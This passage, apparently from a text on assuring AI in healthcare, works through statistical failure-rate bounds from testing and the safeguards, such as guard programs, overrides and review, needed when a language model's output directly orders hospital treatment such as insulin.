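Now suppose the hospital tests a narrower claim, that each sentence correctly reports the record, including any warning about the sample. Staff draw 300 summaries at random from the ward's ordinary work and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, one sets that probability to 5 per cent:

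(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty.

If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, which Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance, therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million, which Bloomfield and Rushby call modest assurance, takes about three million.

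They also write that the number of tests becomes "astronomical" if any of them fail. That is too pessimistic for a target failure rate of 1 per cent. A hospital that had planned to allow one failure would need 473 tests instead of about 300. The larger difficulty is that the engineers will want to fix whatever caused the failure. The repaired system is a different system, so the old passes no longer count automatically.

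The bound also applies only to cases like those tested. If 3 per cent of samples are damaged, a random 300 will include about nine. If the model handles all nine correctly, the hospital can conclude only that the failure rate on damaged samples is below about 28 per cent. A model that mishandled a quarter of damaged samples would pass all nine about 7.5 per cent of the time, and its overall failure rate could still be under 1 per cent. To get a 1 per cent bound for damaged samples, the hospital would have to test about 300 of them.

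The tests may also not be independent. If the 300 summaries come from only 30 patients, and an unusual chart makes the model fail on every summary for that patient, the 300 tests may give little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The bound would then be about 9.5 per cent.

Even a correct bound can leave more uncertainty than it seems to. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, if 300 summaries have passed and nothing else is known, there is only about an even chance that the next 300 will be free of failures. A ward that produces 100 summaries a day would produce those 300 in three days.

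Staff can gather more evidence once the assistant is in use if they keep checking a random sample of its output. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to use such evidence, called bootstrapping, in which engineers justify a short first period of use and the experience from that period helps to justify a longer one. They cite the engineer Philip Koopman, who objects to relying on tests and accumulated experience alone, and they agree that the method needs justified confidence at the outset. They also think that nobody has such confidence in a language model, so the hospital would have to get it from the surrounding checks. The first patients bear more risk than later ones in any case, and the ethical argument has to explain why that is acceptable.

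### When an output is a command

Suppose the hospital connects the assistant to its ordering system. For a reading of 6.1, the assistant produces an order for insulin and glucose, a standard emergency treatment for high potassium, and a pump carries it out. Unlike the statement "Potassium was 6.1", an order can't be true or false, so the case has to show that the treatment is right for this patient, that someone with the authority to do so has allowed the system to order it, and that the pump will deliver what the order specifies.

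When a program receives the output, that program's rules determine what the output means. Insulin usually comes at a strength of 100 units per millilitre. If an insulin order contains "10" in a field meant for units, and the pump's software reads that field in millilitres, the patient will get 1,000 units instead of 10. A nurse reading the order aloud would probably notice the error, but nothing in the field would make the software stop.

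Removing the doctor also makes the earlier calculation misleading. Without the 90 per cent step for the reader's understanding, the product rises from 0.82 to 0.91, but the arrangement is more dangerous because failures that a doctor might have caught now reach the patient directly.

For outputs like these, Tong and colleagues recommend strictly limiting what the system can do by itself and reviewing commands before they take effect. Their category of control tokens also includes passwords and access keys. A filter that hides secrets could keep a password from the wrong person, but it would not stop a machine from executing an order for the wrong dose of insulin, so the hospital needs separate protections against each kind of harm.

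Bloomfield and Rushby's approach suggests placing a guard, a small conventional program, between the model and the pump. The guard might reject any insulin order above a maximum dose or for a patient whose sample was damaged. Engineers can understand such a program completely and prove that it follows its rules. If the model issues 10 wrong orders in every 1,000 and the guard stops 99 per cent of them, one wrong order gets through in every 10,000 orders. But if all ten come from damaged samples for which the analyser gave no haemolysis index, a guard that reads the same record might pass every one. The guard should therefore also require a second blood sample, which could reveal the mistake.

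That rule could harm a patient whose heart rhythm is already changing and who can't wait for the laboratory. Habli and colleagues describe a similar conflict in intensive care. The written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency they may begin on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. An automated system that enforced the written procedure would prevent this. The guard on the ward therefore needs an override for doctors, and the hospital has to monitor how often they use it.

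Habli and colleagues also report an attempt to make a system's treatment decisions safer through training. The system learned from patient records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of its tasks was to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden large changes in dose can be dangerous. The first version recommended them in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers traced this hazard to a detail of the training. They gave the system information about the change in dose and penalised large changes, which cut the figure to 8 per cent, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. A comparison on past cases also can't show how patients would respond to doses that nobody gave them.

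Alexander considers direct control of treatment by generative AI potentially "extremely dangerous", because the technology has almost none of the usual guarantees of safety-critical software. He wants laboratory research, shared standards and specialised methods of analysis to come first. Some commands carry less risk. An unnecessary repeat blood test means another needle for the patient and a few minutes' work for the laboratory, so a hospital could let the assistant order one on much weaker evidence than it would need for insulin.
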